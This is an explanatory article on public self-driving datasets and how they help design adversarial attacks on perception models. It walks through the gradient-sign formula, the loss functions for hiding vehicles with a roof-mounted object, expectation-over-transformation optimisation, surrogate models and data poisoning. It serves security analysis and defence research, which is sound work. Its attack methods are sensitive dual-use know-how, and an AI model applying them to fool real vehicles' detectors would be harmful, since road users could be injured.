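# Public driving datasets and the risk of adversarial attacks on autonomous vehicles

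## What driving datasets contain and what an adversarial attack is

An autonomous vehicle is a car or truck in which software does some or all of the driving. The software relies on cameras, often radar, and in most robotaxis lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. A neural network called the perception model turns the sensor readings into a list of what surrounds the vehicle, such as cars, pedestrians, signs and lane markings, and other software uses that list to plan a path. Some newer "end-to-end" designs use a single network to plan a path directly from the sensor readings.

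Perception models learn from recorded examples, which are expensive to collect and label. Since 2012, universities and companies have published driving datasets that contain synchronised recordings from a vehicle's cameras, lidar and sometimes radar, along with calibration data and labels. Much academic work on self-driving relies on them.

In the early 2010s, computer scientists found that small, deliberate changes to an image can make a neural network misread it. These changes are easier to design when the attacker can inspect the model, but carmakers generally keep their models private. Anyone with a public dataset can instead train a stand-in model, design an attack against it, and then try that attack on the private model. Researchers have to test whether the attack still works there, and how freely driving data should be shared depends partly on the results.

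### One record

The self-driving company Argo AI recorded the Argoverse 2 dataset in six US cities. Argoverse's *Sensor Dataset* guide shows sample rows from the dataset's files. The data is divided into logs. Each log covers about 15 seconds of driving and takes up 1 GB, with about 2,700 camera images and 150 lidar sweeps. Seven cameras form a ring around the roof, and two more face forward as a stereo pair.

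A lidar sweep is one full turn of the scanner. It produces a point cloud, a table with one row for each returned laser pulse. Each row gives the point's position in metres, the strength of the return, the laser that fired and the time within the sweep. One sample sweep has 98,236 rows, none of which records which object the point belongs to.

A separate file gives the vehicle's own position and heading in city-wide coordinates, about 170 times a second in the sample log. Another holds the calibration, which ties the sensors together. It gives each sensor's place and angle on the vehicle (the front centre camera sits 1.63 m ahead of the vehicle's reference point and 1.43 m above it) and each camera's focal length and lens distortion. From these numbers one can compute the pixel at which any lidar point appears. Geiger, Lenz and colleagues, in *Vision meets Robotics*, write the computation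 for the older KITTI dataset as a chain of matrices:

y = P · R · T · x

The point x is a position in the lidar's coordinates. T converts it to the coordinates of a reference camera, R rotates it so that all the cameras share one image plane, and P projects it onto the image. Dividing by depth then gives the pixel position y.

Argoverse 2 also labels each object with a 3D box that records its category, length, width, height, position and orientation, along with an identifier that stays the same from frame to frame. One sample row describes a bollard 75 cm high, 25 m ahead of the car and 2.5 m to the right, with ten lidar points inside its box. The bollard would be roughly 57 pixels tall in the front camera's image, given the camera's focal length of about 1,770 pixels. By comparison, a truck 27 m behind the car has 1,130 lidar points, and a truck cab 138 m ahead has 18. Even a very rich recording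 can therefore give a model little data about small or distant objects.

Each log also has a map. High-definition maps record lanes, crossings and road edges to within centimetres, and many robotaxis use them to locate themselves. *nuScenes Revisited* (Fong, Liong and colleagues, 2025) reports an accuracy of up to 10 cm for the maps in the nuScenes dataset. The robotaxi company nuTonomy (now Motional) released nuScenes in full in 2019. The dataset's annotators labelled two frames a second and discarded any box that contained no lidar or radar points.

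Datasets for end-to-end models are different. In the End-to-End Driving Dataset from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, each record has images from eight cameras, a routing instruction such as "go left", and the vehicle's path over the previous four seconds, without lidar data or object boxes. The label is the path the vehicle took over the next five seconds. Part of the data also has labels from experts, who scored three possible paths from 0 to 10 because a driver often has more than one reasonable choice (Xu, Lin and colleagues, 2025, *WOD-E2E*).

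### The main releases

KITTI went online on 20 March 2012, with funding from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology and the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago. Its makers recorded six hours of driving around Karlsruhe in a Volkswagen station wagon and published the raw data for about a quarter of it. nuScenes added radar and cameras facing in every direction. Scale AI's *nuScenes by Aptiv ImageNet for Autonomous Vehicles* reports 1.4 million images and 1.4 million object boxes in the full release. Waymo's first dataset followed in August 2019 and Argoverse 2 in 2021.

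Driving datasets released in 2025 and 2026 emphasized either volume and geographic range or better sensors. The chipmaker NVIDIA reports in *Which open AV datasets are the largest available for training self-driving models* (2026) that its PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset contains 1,727 hours from 25 countries. For *TruckDrive*, Ghilotti, Palladin and colleagues (2026) fitted a heavy truck with lidar that measures out to 400 m, because a loaded truck at 120 km/h needs at least 150 to 200 m to stop. *The Road Ahead in Autonomous Driving* (Schwarzkopf, Immel and colleagues, 2026) describes KITScenes, which was recorded in three German cities with about three times the lidar point density of any earlier dataset in the paper's comparison.

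| Dataset | Year | Publisher | Sensors | Size | Figures from |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KITTI (raw data) | 2012 | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago | 4 cameras, 1 lidar | about 1.5 hours, 180 GB | Geiger and colleagues |
| nuScenes | 2019 | nuTonomy (now Motional) | 6 cameras, 1 lidar, 5 radars | 1,000 scenes, 5.6 hours | Fong and colleagues |
| Waymo Perception | 2019, since enlarged | Waymo | 5 cameras, 5 lidars | 2,030 segments, 11 hours | Waymo |
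| Argoverse 2 Sensor | 2021 | Argo AI | 9 cameras, 2 lidars | 1,000 scenes, 4.2 hours | Argoverse |
| Waymo End-to-End | 2025 | Waymo | 8 cameras | 5,000 segments of 20 seconds | Waymo |
| PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles | 2025 | NVIDIA | 7 cameras, 1 lidar; radar on about half the clips | 310,895 clips, 1,727 hours | NVIDIA, Schwarzkopf and colleagues |
| TruckDrive | 2026 | Torc Robotics, Princeton University | 11 to 15 cameras, 10 lidars, 10 radars | 475,000 samples, 165,000 of them labelled | Ghilotti and colleagues |
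| KITScenes | 2026 | Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, FZI Research Center | 9 cameras, 7 lidars, 3 radars | 2,079 scenes, 11.8 hours | Schwarzkopf and colleagues |

Some of these sizes are uncertain. Xu and colleagues report that Waymo's End-to-End dataset has 4,021 segments and lasts "approximately 12 hours", but Waymo's own site lists 5,000 segments. At 20 seconds each, even 4,021 segments would last 22 hours. It was also unclear for a while whether TruckDrive had been released. Its makers announced a download in March 2026, but Schwarzkopf and colleagues wrote in June that no data had appeared. *Towards Safer Cities* (2026) lists it as released.

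Not all recorded hours are labelled, and labels matter a great deal for training a detector. Schwarzkopf and colleagues note that NVIDIA's large collection has no public annotations, but one subset, *PhysicalAI Autonomous Vehicles NCore*, includes 3D boxes that software produced. This subset, from March 2026, has about 1,100 clips, or roughly six hours, which is about the size of nuScenes. The remaining hours are still useful because an existing detector can label them. Waymo did this for its Motion Dataset, using a model trained on the Perception Dataset to draw the boxes for 574 hours of driving.

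Several publishers claim to have the largest dataset. In *LeRobot goes to driving school*, the German company Yaak says the largest is L2D, which it built with the AI platform Hugging Face. Yaak gives L2D's size as more than 90 terabytes and a million episodes, which can't be converted into the hours NVIDIA uses. The nuPlan dataset has about 1,200 hours, but according to *ReDrive* (2026), only 120 of them include full sensor data. Publishers are still releasing new datasets. On 8 September, Motional (2026) published nuReasoning, a dataset of rare situations meant to train models that reason about driving.

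### Why companies gave the data away

When Waymo launched its dataset in August 2019, Drago Anguelov, the company's head of research, said the field was "currently hampered by a lack of suitable datasets", according to *Waymo Open Dataset available for autonomous vehicle researchers* (Crowe, 2019). Vijaysai Patnaik, a product lead, said the aim was to help researchers who could hardly get such data any other way. Lyft and Argo AI had recently released datasets too, and Crowe raised the possibility that the companies were conceding how hard full self-driving had turned out to be, which Anguelov denied.

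Anguelov gave a slightly different reason in Inverse's *Waymo's Huge Self-Driving Car Dataset Could Help Researchers Toward Level 5*, saying that good data would lead academics to "ask the right questions". This helps outside researchers, but it also steers their work towards problems Waymo cares about. The company gave up little in return, since its licence ruled out commercial use and it described the release as a fraction of the data on which it trains its own driving system. The smaller size also matters for security, because a stand-in model trained on the public data learns from similar streets and sensors but from far less material.

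NVIDIA's reasons are more openly commercial. It permits commercial development under its licence and presents the dataset alongside its own simulation software and processors.

Neither Crowe nor Inverse reported any discussion of misuse at the 2019 launch.

### The vocabulary of attacks

An adversarial attack is a change to an input or a scene that is designed to make a model err. For example, a research group might test whether a printed patch on a stop sign makes a carmaker's camera system miss the sign. If the patch works, it is an adversarial attack, and also a physical attack because the group put a real print on a real sign. A branch that happens to hide the sign is neither, because nobody designed it to fool a model.

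The carmaker's model is the target model. The carmaker's own engineers have the model's weights, the millions of learned numbers that determine its output, so if they run the test, their attack is white-box. The research group does not have the weights, but it can buy the car, drive it towards the sign and watch the dashboard display, so its attack is black-box.

With a black-box target, the group has two main options. It can try patch after patch and keep whatever works, which is slow with a real car. Or it can train its own sign detector, called a surrogate model, and design the patch on that. It could train the detector on Argoverse 2, for instance, where stop signs are one of 30 labelled categories. If the patch also makes the car miss the sign, the attack has transferred, meaning it worked on a model the group did not design it against.

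A universal attack is one object or pattern designed to work across many scenes. A pattern computed for a single photograph may fail if the camera moves a metre. A sticker on a street sign has to work across at least some range of conditions, because an approaching car films it from changing distances and in changing light. The usual method is to search for one pattern that raises the model's average error over a large set of images.

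### The one-step gradient attack

The simplest way to compute an attack needs a single formula. Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy published it in 2014 as the fast gradient sign method:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ L(f(x; θ), y))

- x is the original input, for example a camera image written as a long list of pixel values, and x′ is the altered image.
- f is the model, θ its weights, and f(x; θ) its output for the image x.
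- y is the correct answer, such as "stop sign".
- L is the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct answer.
- ∇ₓ L is the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. For every pixel value it gives the direction and rate at which the loss changes when that value rises slightly.
- sign keeps only the direction: +1, −1 or 0.
- ε (epsilon) is a small number that sets how far any pixel value may move.

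Ordinary training adjusts the weights to lower the loss on a fixed image. The attack uses the same calculus to adjust the image so that the loss rises, while the weights stay fixed.

Tiny changes can be enough because there are so many of them. For small ε, the loss rises by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. A front camera image in Argoverse 2 has about 9.5 million colour values, so even small contributions can add up to a large increase. In the best-known example from 2014, a network classified a photograph as a panda with 58% confidence. After a change too faint for a person to notice, it classified the picture as a gibbon with 99% confidence.

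The formula requires the model's weights, θ, so an attacker who lacks them can apply it only to a surrogate model. It also alters every pixel independently, which someone at the roadside cannot do. Physical attacks change only an object's surface and take many small steps instead of one, tested over varied views, but they still use the gradient to choose each change.

### When an attack counts as a success

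To say that a detector has missed an object, researchers need a rule for when a predicted box matches the labelled one. The common measure is intersection over union, or IoU:

IoU = area of overlap of the two boxes ÷ total area they cover together

IoU ranges from 0 for boxes that don't overlap to 1 for identical boxes. For 3D boxes, it is calculated from volume instead of area. KITTI's benchmark requires an IoU of at least 0.7 for cars. If a car is 4.5 m long and the predicted box is the right size but 1 m too far forward, the boxes share 3.5 m of length and together cover 5.5 m. The IoU is then 0.64, so the car counts as missed even though the model detected it in almost the right place. Fong and colleagues object that scores based on IoU mix errors of position, size and orientation. nuScenes instead matches boxes by the distance between their centres. An attack that only shifts boxes slightly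 could therefore look strong on KITTI and weak on nuScenes.

The attack success rate is the share of trials in which the attack causes the intended error. It depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a detector misses a stop sign in 10 of 100 frames without an attack, and in those 10 plus 50 more once a patch is on the sign. The success rate is 60% over all frames, or 56% over the 90 frames in which the detector had worked before. Neither figure is the chance that the car runs the sign. At 20 frames a second, a detector that misses the sign in 60% of frames may still detect it several times each second, which may be enough for a system that tracks objects over time.

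### Altered scenes, false signals and poisoned data

News reports and even research papers sometimes treat three different kinds of tampering as one. They differ in where the false information enters.

When an attacker alters the scene, the sensors still work properly. The camera accurately records the patch on the stop sign, but the perception model interprets the image incorrectly. A better model could in principle remove the problem.

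Signal injection corrupts the measurement itself. An attacker might fire laser pulses at a lidar, timed so that the scanner records points where there is no object. A model that then reports an obstacle has processed its input correctly, so the remedy is mostly to improve the sensor or compare its data with that of other sensors. Signal injection is also a physical adversarial attack if the attacker uses a surrogate model to choose the false points that a model will most reliably detect as a car.

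In data poisoning, an attacker tampers with training data before the vehicle is on the road, so that models trained on that data misbehave. For example, the attacker might add images in which stop signs with a small yellow square are labeled "speed limit". A model trained on these images may work normally until it processes an image of a sign with such a square. In the other two kinds of tampering, the attacker can use a public dataset to train a surrogate model without changing the data. A developer can guard against poisoning by checking that a downloaded dataset matches the publisher's original, provided the original is clean.

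## What public data contribute to the design of an attack

Researchers design most physical attacks on a computer first. They simulate an object in a scene, run a detector on the result, and adjust the object until the detector fails. Public driving data can help at every step, but an attacker can get much of that help from other sources.

| Step | Part of the dataset used | What an attacker without it would need |
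|---|---|---|
| Obtain scenes | Camera images and lidar sweeps | Own recordings, web images or a simulator |
| Get a surrogate model | Sensor data and labels for training | Weights that someone else has released |
| Insert a simulated object | Calibration, lidar points, 3D boxes | Own calibration, estimated distances, a detector to locate vehicles |
| Optimise over many scenes | Variety of scenes, 3D boxes | Random simulated views, boxes drawn by a detector |
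| Test on other scenes | Recordings left out of the optimisation | A simulator, or photographs of the real object |

Tu, Li and colleagues (2021) at Uber's self-driving division, Uber ATG, designed a single object that, when placed on a car's roof, often hides the car from a detector that combines camera and lidar data. They call the car the host vehicle in their paper, *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Multi-sensor Perception Systems in Self Driving*. Tu, Ren and colleagues (2020) had tried the same placement against lidar-only detectors in *Physically Realizable Adversarial Examples for LiDAR Object Detection*, noting that cars do carry furniture and sports equipment on their roofs.

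### Scenes and a surrogate model

For the 2021 study, Tu and colleagues took front-camera images, lidar sweeps and labelled boxes from KITTI. They counted a vehicle again in each frame where it appeared, which gave 12,284 vehicles. They also used XENITH, a new dataset with 77,818 vehicles, which a fleet of self-driving cars recorded in North American cities.

Their detector, MMF, combines camera and lidar data. The attack was white-box, so it needed no surrogate. An outsider attacking a private model would have to train or download a similar detector. In *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) rebuilt the lidar-only attack largely from public parts. They downloaded five detectors already trained on KITTI and replaced Uber's internal collection of car shapes with models from the public ApolloScape dataset.

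Downloading a trained detector saves the work of training one, but someone still needed a driving dataset to train it. The detector may also depend on the sensor that recorded its training data. Cheng and colleagues point out that the strength of laser returns varies widely between lidar models, so detectors trained on different datasets may learn different patterns from it. They set the return strength to zero for every point and used only the geometry.

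### Adding the object to a recording

The simulated object is a mesh, a surface made of small triangles. The program can move the triangles' corners and change their colours, while the rest of the scene stays as recorded.

Placing an object on a vehicle's roof first requires finding the roof, which may have only a few lidar points on it. Tu and colleagues fitted a complete car shape to the points on each vehicle and used that shape to locate the roof. The vehicle's heading determines which way the object faces.

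The program adds the object to the lidar sweep by retracing the scanner's laser rays, using the real device's number of beams and rotation rate. It adds a point wherever a ray hits the mesh. For the camera image, it uses the recorded calibration to compute which pixels the mesh would cover, then colours them, approximating the effect of sunlight.

If another vehicle stands in front of the object, the program must remove the hidden part from both the lidar and camera recordings. This is easy with lidar because every point has a known distance, so the program can keep the nearer of two overlapping points. Photographs don't include distances, so Tu and colleagues projected the lidar points onto the image and used a second network to estimate the distance of the pixels in between. Someone with only camera footage would have to estimate all the distances from the images.

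Every calculation from the mesh to the detector's output has a gradient, so the program can adjust the mesh's shape and colours much as the one-step attack adjusts pixels. Tu and colleagues left out shadows, transparency and reflective materials, and tested the object only in altered recordings.

### The losses for missed and false detections

A detector first produces many candidate boxes, each with a confidence score between 0 and 1, and then reports the best ones. To make it miss the host vehicle, the attack has to lower the score of every candidate b that overlaps the vehicle's labelled box b*:

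L_miss = − Σ IoU(b, b*) · log(1 − s(b))

Here s(b) is the candidate's score. A candidate that fits the car perfectly adds 2.3 to the loss if its score is 0.9, but only 0.1 if its score is 0.1. A candidate that fits poorly adds less at the same score, because its IoU is lower.

The second loss concerns vehicles that do not exist. It covers only candidates that overlap no labelled object:

L_false = Σ log(1 − s(b))

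This number falls as the scores rise, so minimising it makes the detector more likely to report an object where there is none. Both losses depend on the labels, which a detector's own output can partly replace. Cheng and colleagues had a synthetic dataset without bounding boxes, so they ran the detector on the unaltered scenes and kept the boxes that mostly coincided with points labelled as cars.

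Tu and colleagues then searched for the mesh M with the lowest average loss:

M* = argmin E[L_miss + λ₁ · L_false + λ₂ · L_smooth]

E is the average over the recorded scenes, L_smooth is a penalty for jagged surfaces, and the two λ values set how much each term counts. Because the average runs over all the vehicles in the dataset, the attack is universal. The 2020 study contrasts this with an earlier lidar attack, whose designers had only a few hundred frames of their own and optimised their object for a few specific ones, so it might not work elsewhere.

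Tu and colleagues counted an attack as successful if it hid a vehicle or produced at least one false detection. A vehicle counted as hidden if the detector had found it with an IoU above 0.7 before the attack and no longer did so afterwards. The attack succeeded in 35% of cases on KITTI and 50% on XENITH, compared with 8% and 9% for objects of random shape and colour. Most successes were hidden vehicles. The rates were much lower when the researchers designed the object on one dataset and tested it on the other.

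### Optimising over viewing conditions

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had already worked out how to optimise one pattern for many views. They named the method Expectation over Transformation. For an attack on an image classifier, it solves this problem:

maximise over x′: E_{t∼T}[log P(y′ | t(x′))]

subject to: E_{t∼T}[d(t(x′), t(x))] < ε

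- x is the original pattern and x′ the altered one.
- t is one viewing condition, such as a certain angle, distance and brightness, and T is the range of conditions with their probabilities.
- t(x′) is the picture a camera would take of the altered pattern under that condition.
- P(y′ | t(x′)) is the probability the classifier gives to y′, the wrong label the attacker wants.
- d measures how different two pictures look, and ε limits the average difference.

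Suppose there are three equally likely views. One pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.99 in the first view and 0.01 in the other two, so the average logarithm of its probabilities is −3.07. A second pattern gives the wrong label a probability of 0.6 in all three views, for an average of −0.51, so the method ranks it higher. In practice, nobody can compute the average over all possible views, so the program draws a few at random, improves the pattern a little, and repeats.

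None of this requires a driving dataset. Athalye and colleagues simulated a toy turtle in random poses against plain backgrounds, then 3D-printed it. A classifier labelled the printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from different viewpoints. But they also explain that one would have to model all physical phenomena perfectly to know the true range of conditions, so the attacker has to guess at T.

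Real recordings help an attacker estimate the conditions in which a camera will see an object. For every vehicle in KITTI, the distance, angle, background and lighting occurred together on a real road, whereas a program that chooses each separately may produce combinations that hardly ever occur. *AdvScene* (Yuan and Zhang, 2026) simulated patches on traffic signs in 28 scenes from Waymo's data. A passing car sees a roadside sign from one side, so moving the camera one way made the sign more oblique or pushed it towards the edge of the image, and the patches' effect fell off unevenly in the two directions. An attacker who assumed that all angles were equally likely would optimise for many views that no passing car has.

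Datasets also have gaps. XENITH, for example, contains only daytime recordings, so it can't show how an object would look under headlights. Even with more scenes, a good average success rate can hide conditions in which the attack reliably fails. *R-PGA* (Lou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) compared three camouflage patterns for cars that other groups had optimised for average success. Detectors still found the cars from much the same angles with all three.

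### Keeping the camera and lidar consistent

MMF projects image features into 3D space and joins them to the lidar features at the same location, so a simulated object has to be in the same place in the image and the lidar data. If an attacker's estimate of the camera's angle were wrong by one degree, the object would be about 31 pixels out of place at the focal length of Argoverse 2's front camera, equivalent to 35 cm at a distance of 20 m. The attacker would then be optimising against a combination of image and lidar data that no real object produces, and the finished object might not work.

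Timing causes similar errors. A camera takes its picture almost instantly, but a lidar that turns ten times a second needs a tenth of a second for one sweep, during which a car passing at 15 m/s moves 1.5 m. Tu and colleagues note that the projection of a lidar point onto the image is out of date if the point was measured before or after the picture, and that a shift of a few pixels can connect the object's image features to lidar points far behind it. They think this is one reason their object made the detector report distant vehicles that were not there. Recorded data contain these timing errors, which a simulator that triggers all its sensors at the same instant would leave out.

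An attacker may not have to optimise for both sensors. When Tu and colleagues used only the camera branch of the network to adjust the mesh, the attack still succeeded in 28% of cases on KITTI, compared with 35% for both branches and 10% for the lidar branch alone. On XENITH, the camera branch alone did practically as well as both. But even in the camera-only runs, the researchers rendered the object into the lidar sweep and used lidar to work out which pixels to hide, so we can't infer from these results how well an attacker without lidar data would do.

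Other researchers have fooled fused models in different ways. According to *Navigating Threats* (2024), a survey of physical attacks on lidar, the "frustum attack" changes only the lidar data but keeps them consistent with the camera image. *Invisible for both Camera and LiDAR* (2021) describes objects whose shape alone hides them from both sensors. In 100 driving scenarios from KITTI, this attack succeeded more than 91% of the time. That figure isn't comparable with the 35% that Tu and colleagues reported, because their object had to hide an entire car, not just itself.

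### Testing on other scenes

An adversarial object may depend on peculiarities of the scenes used to design it, so researchers test it on scenes they set aside. Tu and colleagues (2020) split KITTI into 6,864 vehicles for training and 6,544 for validation. The main text of the 2021 paper does not describe such a split, so the 35% it reports may be somewhat higher than the result would be on new streets.

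An attacker without spare recordings could paste the pattern into other pictures, use a simulator, or make the object and photograph it. Tests that skip making the object can be badly wrong. Yuan and Zhang printed patches, attached them to seven objects, including three traffic signs, and took about 300 pictures of each. They counted a success when a classifier gave the label the attacker had chosen. For pictures taken within a metre and at an angle of more than 45 degrees, pasting a digitally tilted patch into the image predicted 60% success, but the printed patches succeeded in 0.2% of these pictures.

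Yuan and Zhang's own method did much better. It reconstructs the scene in 3D from many photographs and attaches the patch to the reconstructed surface. Over all pictures, it predicted a success rate of 46.0%, and the real rate was 45.3%. But for nearly frontal views from beyond three metres, it predicted 42% when the real rate was 25%. Cars mostly encounter signs from farther away than that, so the method is least reliable at the distances that matter in a driving test.

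In *REAP*, Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022) tested simulated patches on real street photographs from the Mapillary Vistas collection, adjusting each patch to match the sign's angle and lighting. They counted an attack as successful if the detector recognised the sign without the patch but missed or misclassified it with the patch. With the smallest patch, the success rate against one common detector was 73% on synthetic signs but 39% on photographed ones. Across many kinds of sign, results on synthetic images poorly predicted even which attacks would work best on the photographs.

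Hingun and colleagues needed very few real images to design the patches. They used 50 for each group of signs in this comparison, and only five for each class in their larger benchmark, partly to leave enough for testing. A large public dataset may therefore be more useful for testing attacks on signs than for designing them.

### How good are the substitutes?

Research on digital attacks also suggests that an attacker can succeed with little data. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) showed that a pattern computed from a very small set of images could fool a classifier on other images. In *Enhancing Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation through Gradient Aggregation* (2023), patterns computed from 500 images fooled three older classifiers about 90% of the time, close to the rate with 10,000 images. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations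 in Image Classification* (2023) found that reducing the number of images, even to 100, had little effect. More data did help in *Learning Universal Adversarial Perturbations with Generative Models* (2017), where a pattern learned from 50 images fooled a classifier on only 17% of new images.

An attacker's images need not resemble those the target model was trained on. In *Cross-Domain Transferability of Adversarial Perturbations* (2019), patterns learned from paintings, cartoons or medical images fooled classifiers of ordinary photographs, at best about 99% of the time. Huan, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack*, created perturbations without any knowledge of the target's training data. Training a surrogate model can also require few real images or none. *Adversarial Pixel Restoration as a Pretext Task for Transferable Perturbations*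 (2022) describes how to train one from a few unlabelled or unrelated images, and Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *DaST*, trained one with no real images. A model on Microsoft's Azure platform misclassified 98% of the pictures they designed using that surrogate.

These experiments differ greatly from an attack on the road. They involved altering image files directly to fool classifiers, which give one label to a whole picture. An object on a vehicle's roof occupies a small part of the scene and has to work from many angles. Tu and colleagues also do not report, in their main experiments, how well their attack would have worked with 500 vehicles instead of 12,284.

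Attackers can also design physical attacks on camera systems without driving datasets. Lou and colleagues photographed their target object from many sides and used detectors trained on COCO, a general collection of web images. They used a simulator to learn how backgrounds change with the light, and tested their printed pattern on a toy car. *ComplicitSplat* (2025), which covers attacks involving vehicles and stop signs, uses scenes from the researchers' own photographs, computer graphics and files they found online.

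Only Hingun and colleagues come close to directly comparing real data with a substitute. They designed some patches on real street images and others on synthetic signs, then tested both on real images. The detectors had been trained to resist patches, and few attacks of either kind worked. Against one detector, patches designed on real images succeeded 5.1% of the time and those designed on synthetic signs 2.7%. Against a second, the rates were 17.7% and 12.2%, but elsewhere the paper gives the 17.7% figure as 12.7%, which would leave almost no difference. Against the third, both rates were below 1%. Real images helped little, if at all, and the test provides little evidence about detectors that haven't been trained to resist patches.

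Simulators can stand in for recorded lidar data and provide exact labels and calibration, but results obtained in them may not hold on real data. Cheng and colleagues measured an attack's success as the percentage drop in a detector's average precision. With one detector, SECOND, an ordinary sphere on the roof caused a drop of 1.3% on KITTI and 44% on synthetic scenes from the CARLA simulator. The optimised object caused drops of 8% and 43% respectively, so someone working only in the simulator could not have told that the optimisation had improved the attack. The detector had been trained on KITTI, and its unfamiliarity with synthetic data probably explains part of this. Cheng and colleagues also printed an object designed in simulation and report that it worked against a real lidar, though only in a small-scale demonstration.

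Attackers could also record their own data. A dashcam would capture the road where they planned to place the object, which a public dataset probably doesn't cover, and would film signs from the same side as other passing cars. It would not supply lidar data, object boxes or a calibration between sensors, though a person could add these with a lidar and a lot of work. None of these studies designed an attack from dashcam footage or used released weights from a driver-assistance system on the market, so they offer no evidence on how well either would work.

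Public multi-sensor data are probably most useful for attacking models that combine camera and lidar, because web images can't replace them and recording them is expensive. This is an inference from what the method requires. To measure the benefit, researchers would have to design two versions of the roof object, one with KITTI and one with a simulator or a few home-made recordings, and test both on the same vehicles. None of the lidar and fusion studies above made that comparison.

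## How the releases changed research on attacks and defences

Researchers published more attacks after public driving datasets were released, as would be expected if the data make attacks easier to design. But so much else changed in the same years that the releases may have had little to do with the increase. Research on defences has also grown, though there is still far less of it.

### Growth since 2017

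In *SoK* (short for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security), Shen, Wang and colleagues (2022) counted the papers on attacks and defences that appeared up to 2021. They searched the leading conferences in security, computer vision, machine learning and robotics, and kept only studies with a plausible link to real vehicles. They excluded studies that altered image files without explaining how anyone could do the same on the road. Of the 53 papers they kept, 48 presented new attacks and 8 presented defences. The earliest dates from 2017, and 85% appeared after 2019.

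The 2017 paper concluded that there was "no need to worry" about adversarial attacks on object detection in cars. In 2018, two papers demonstrated physical attacks on camera detectors, and the number of papers then rose quickly. More than 86% of the work concerned perception, mostly cameras (60%) and lidar (21.5%). Nobody had attacked the software that predicts how other road users will move or the software that plans the vehicle's path. Two-thirds of the attacks were white-box and 9% were black-box.

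Most researchers tested their attack on only one component. The survey by Shen and colleagues has 63 entries, with some papers listed more than once because they cover several components. Only 16 entries (25.4%) include a test of a whole driving system, real or simulated. The share was 7.4% for attacks on camera object detection, the most common target. In a similar survey of drone security, every attack paper included a test of the whole system. Cost probably explains much of the difference, since a self-driving research car costs about $250,000 and also needs a test track.

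Tests of a single component can be very misleading. Shen and colleagues cite an estimate that an attack with a success rate of up to 98% against a camera detector may still fail to disrupt the software that tracks objects over time. They also simulated attacks on stop-sign detection under 45 combinations of speed, weather and lighting, and the results for the detector often contradicted those for the simulated car.

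The field's growth since 2021 is harder to measure. Khan, Islam and Hasan (2026) selected 48 papers from 2019 to 2025 for *SoK*, another survey of the same type. Shen and colleagues found more papers over a shorter period, but the difference reflects selection rules, not a decline in research. *Navigating Threats* lists 13 physical attacks on lidar alone: two a year from 2019 to 2021, none in 2022, three in 2023 and four in 2024. Growth in lidar attacks, at least, looks steady rather than exponential.

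Khan and colleagues found some of the same weaknesses. Only 15 of their 48 papers include real-world tests, and only seven are about systems that combine sensors, although most robotaxis use such systems. The count of 15 isn't comparable with the 16 entries in the older survey, because that survey also counted simulations of a whole vehicle.

### Which datasets attack papers use

Khan and colleagues list the datasets used in each of the 48 papers they review. KITTI appears in 20 papers, and SemanticKITTI, a version with a label for every lidar point, in another four. nuScenes appears in two, and the Waymo and Argoverse datasets in none.

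| Sensor attacked | Papers | Papers using KITTI or SemanticKITTI |
|---|---|---|
| Camera | 17 | 5 |
| Lidar | 17 | 14 |
| Radar | 7 | 1 |
| Several sensors combined | 7 | 4 |

Research on lidar attacks therefore depends heavily on recordings from one German city. Of the three lidar papers that did not use these recordings, two used nuScenes. The camera papers used a much wider range of material, including general web images and collections of traffic signs. This fits the earlier finding that an attacker can often replace driving recordings with other data when the target is a camera model, but less easily when it uses lidar.

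Five of the seven radar papers used no dataset, and a sixth used one its authors made. Several of these research groups worked with radio equipment or signal simulators.

Newer studies often use nuScenes. Examples include *SABER* (2025), which designs objects that hide a nearby car from camera-based detectors, and *Agent-OBJ* (2026), which uses a language model to help design objects that fool both a camera detector and one that combines camera and lidar data. These are only two examples, but nuScenes may be starting to replace KITTI as the usual choice.

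### Did the releases cause the growth?

The timing of the releases does not fit well with the idea that they prompted research on attacks and defences. KITTI, by far the most used dataset, went online in 2012, five years before the first paper counted by Shen and colleagues. The datasets that companies released in 2019 came at about the right time, but hardly any of the papers in the later survey used them. These datasets could still have had an indirect effect, for example by attracting researchers to self-driving or by helping them build better detectors, which then became targets for attacks.

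Several other causes are plausible. Shen and colleagues note that by 2017 researchers had begun to apply adversarial attacks to many real-world uses of machine learning, so the work on driving may have been part of a wider trend. Trained detectors were also becoming easy to download.

Open driving software spread in the same years. According to *Navigating Threats*, Apollo, an open-source driving system from the Chinese company Baidu, has been in testing since 2017 and has attracted over 100 partners. Autoware is another open system, and openpilot is an open driver-assistance system that people can install in ordinary cars. Simulators such as CARLA and LGSVL let researchers connect such software to a virtual car. With these tools, a university group could study a complete driving system without a carmaker's permission, which it could not do with a dataset alone. Researchers also had more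 reason to look for weaknesses once robotaxis were carrying passengers.

Radar is a small test of whether releasing data leads to research on attacks. nuScenes has included radar recordings since 2019, yet none of the seven radar papers used it. Most of those attacks interfere with the radio signal itself, so the recordings may not have helped much. Seven papers are too few to settle the question, but they show that attack research can develop without public driving data.

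I put more weight on the lidar papers. Sixteen of the 17 used a public driving dataset, and many university groups would have struggled to record their own. Public data probably made much of that work possible, or at least much cheaper, even if no particular release set off the growth. A better test would compare driving with other fields where attack research grew over the same period, such as speech recognition. If the growth there was similar, the driving datasets would explain little of the growth in driving research.

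### What shared benchmarks do to the results

A common dataset makes attacks easier to compare. KITTI has 7,481 frames with public labels, and researchers commonly use the same split of 3,712 for training and 3,769 for validation. If two groups attack the same detector on the same frames, the choice of driving scenes can't explain a difference in their results.

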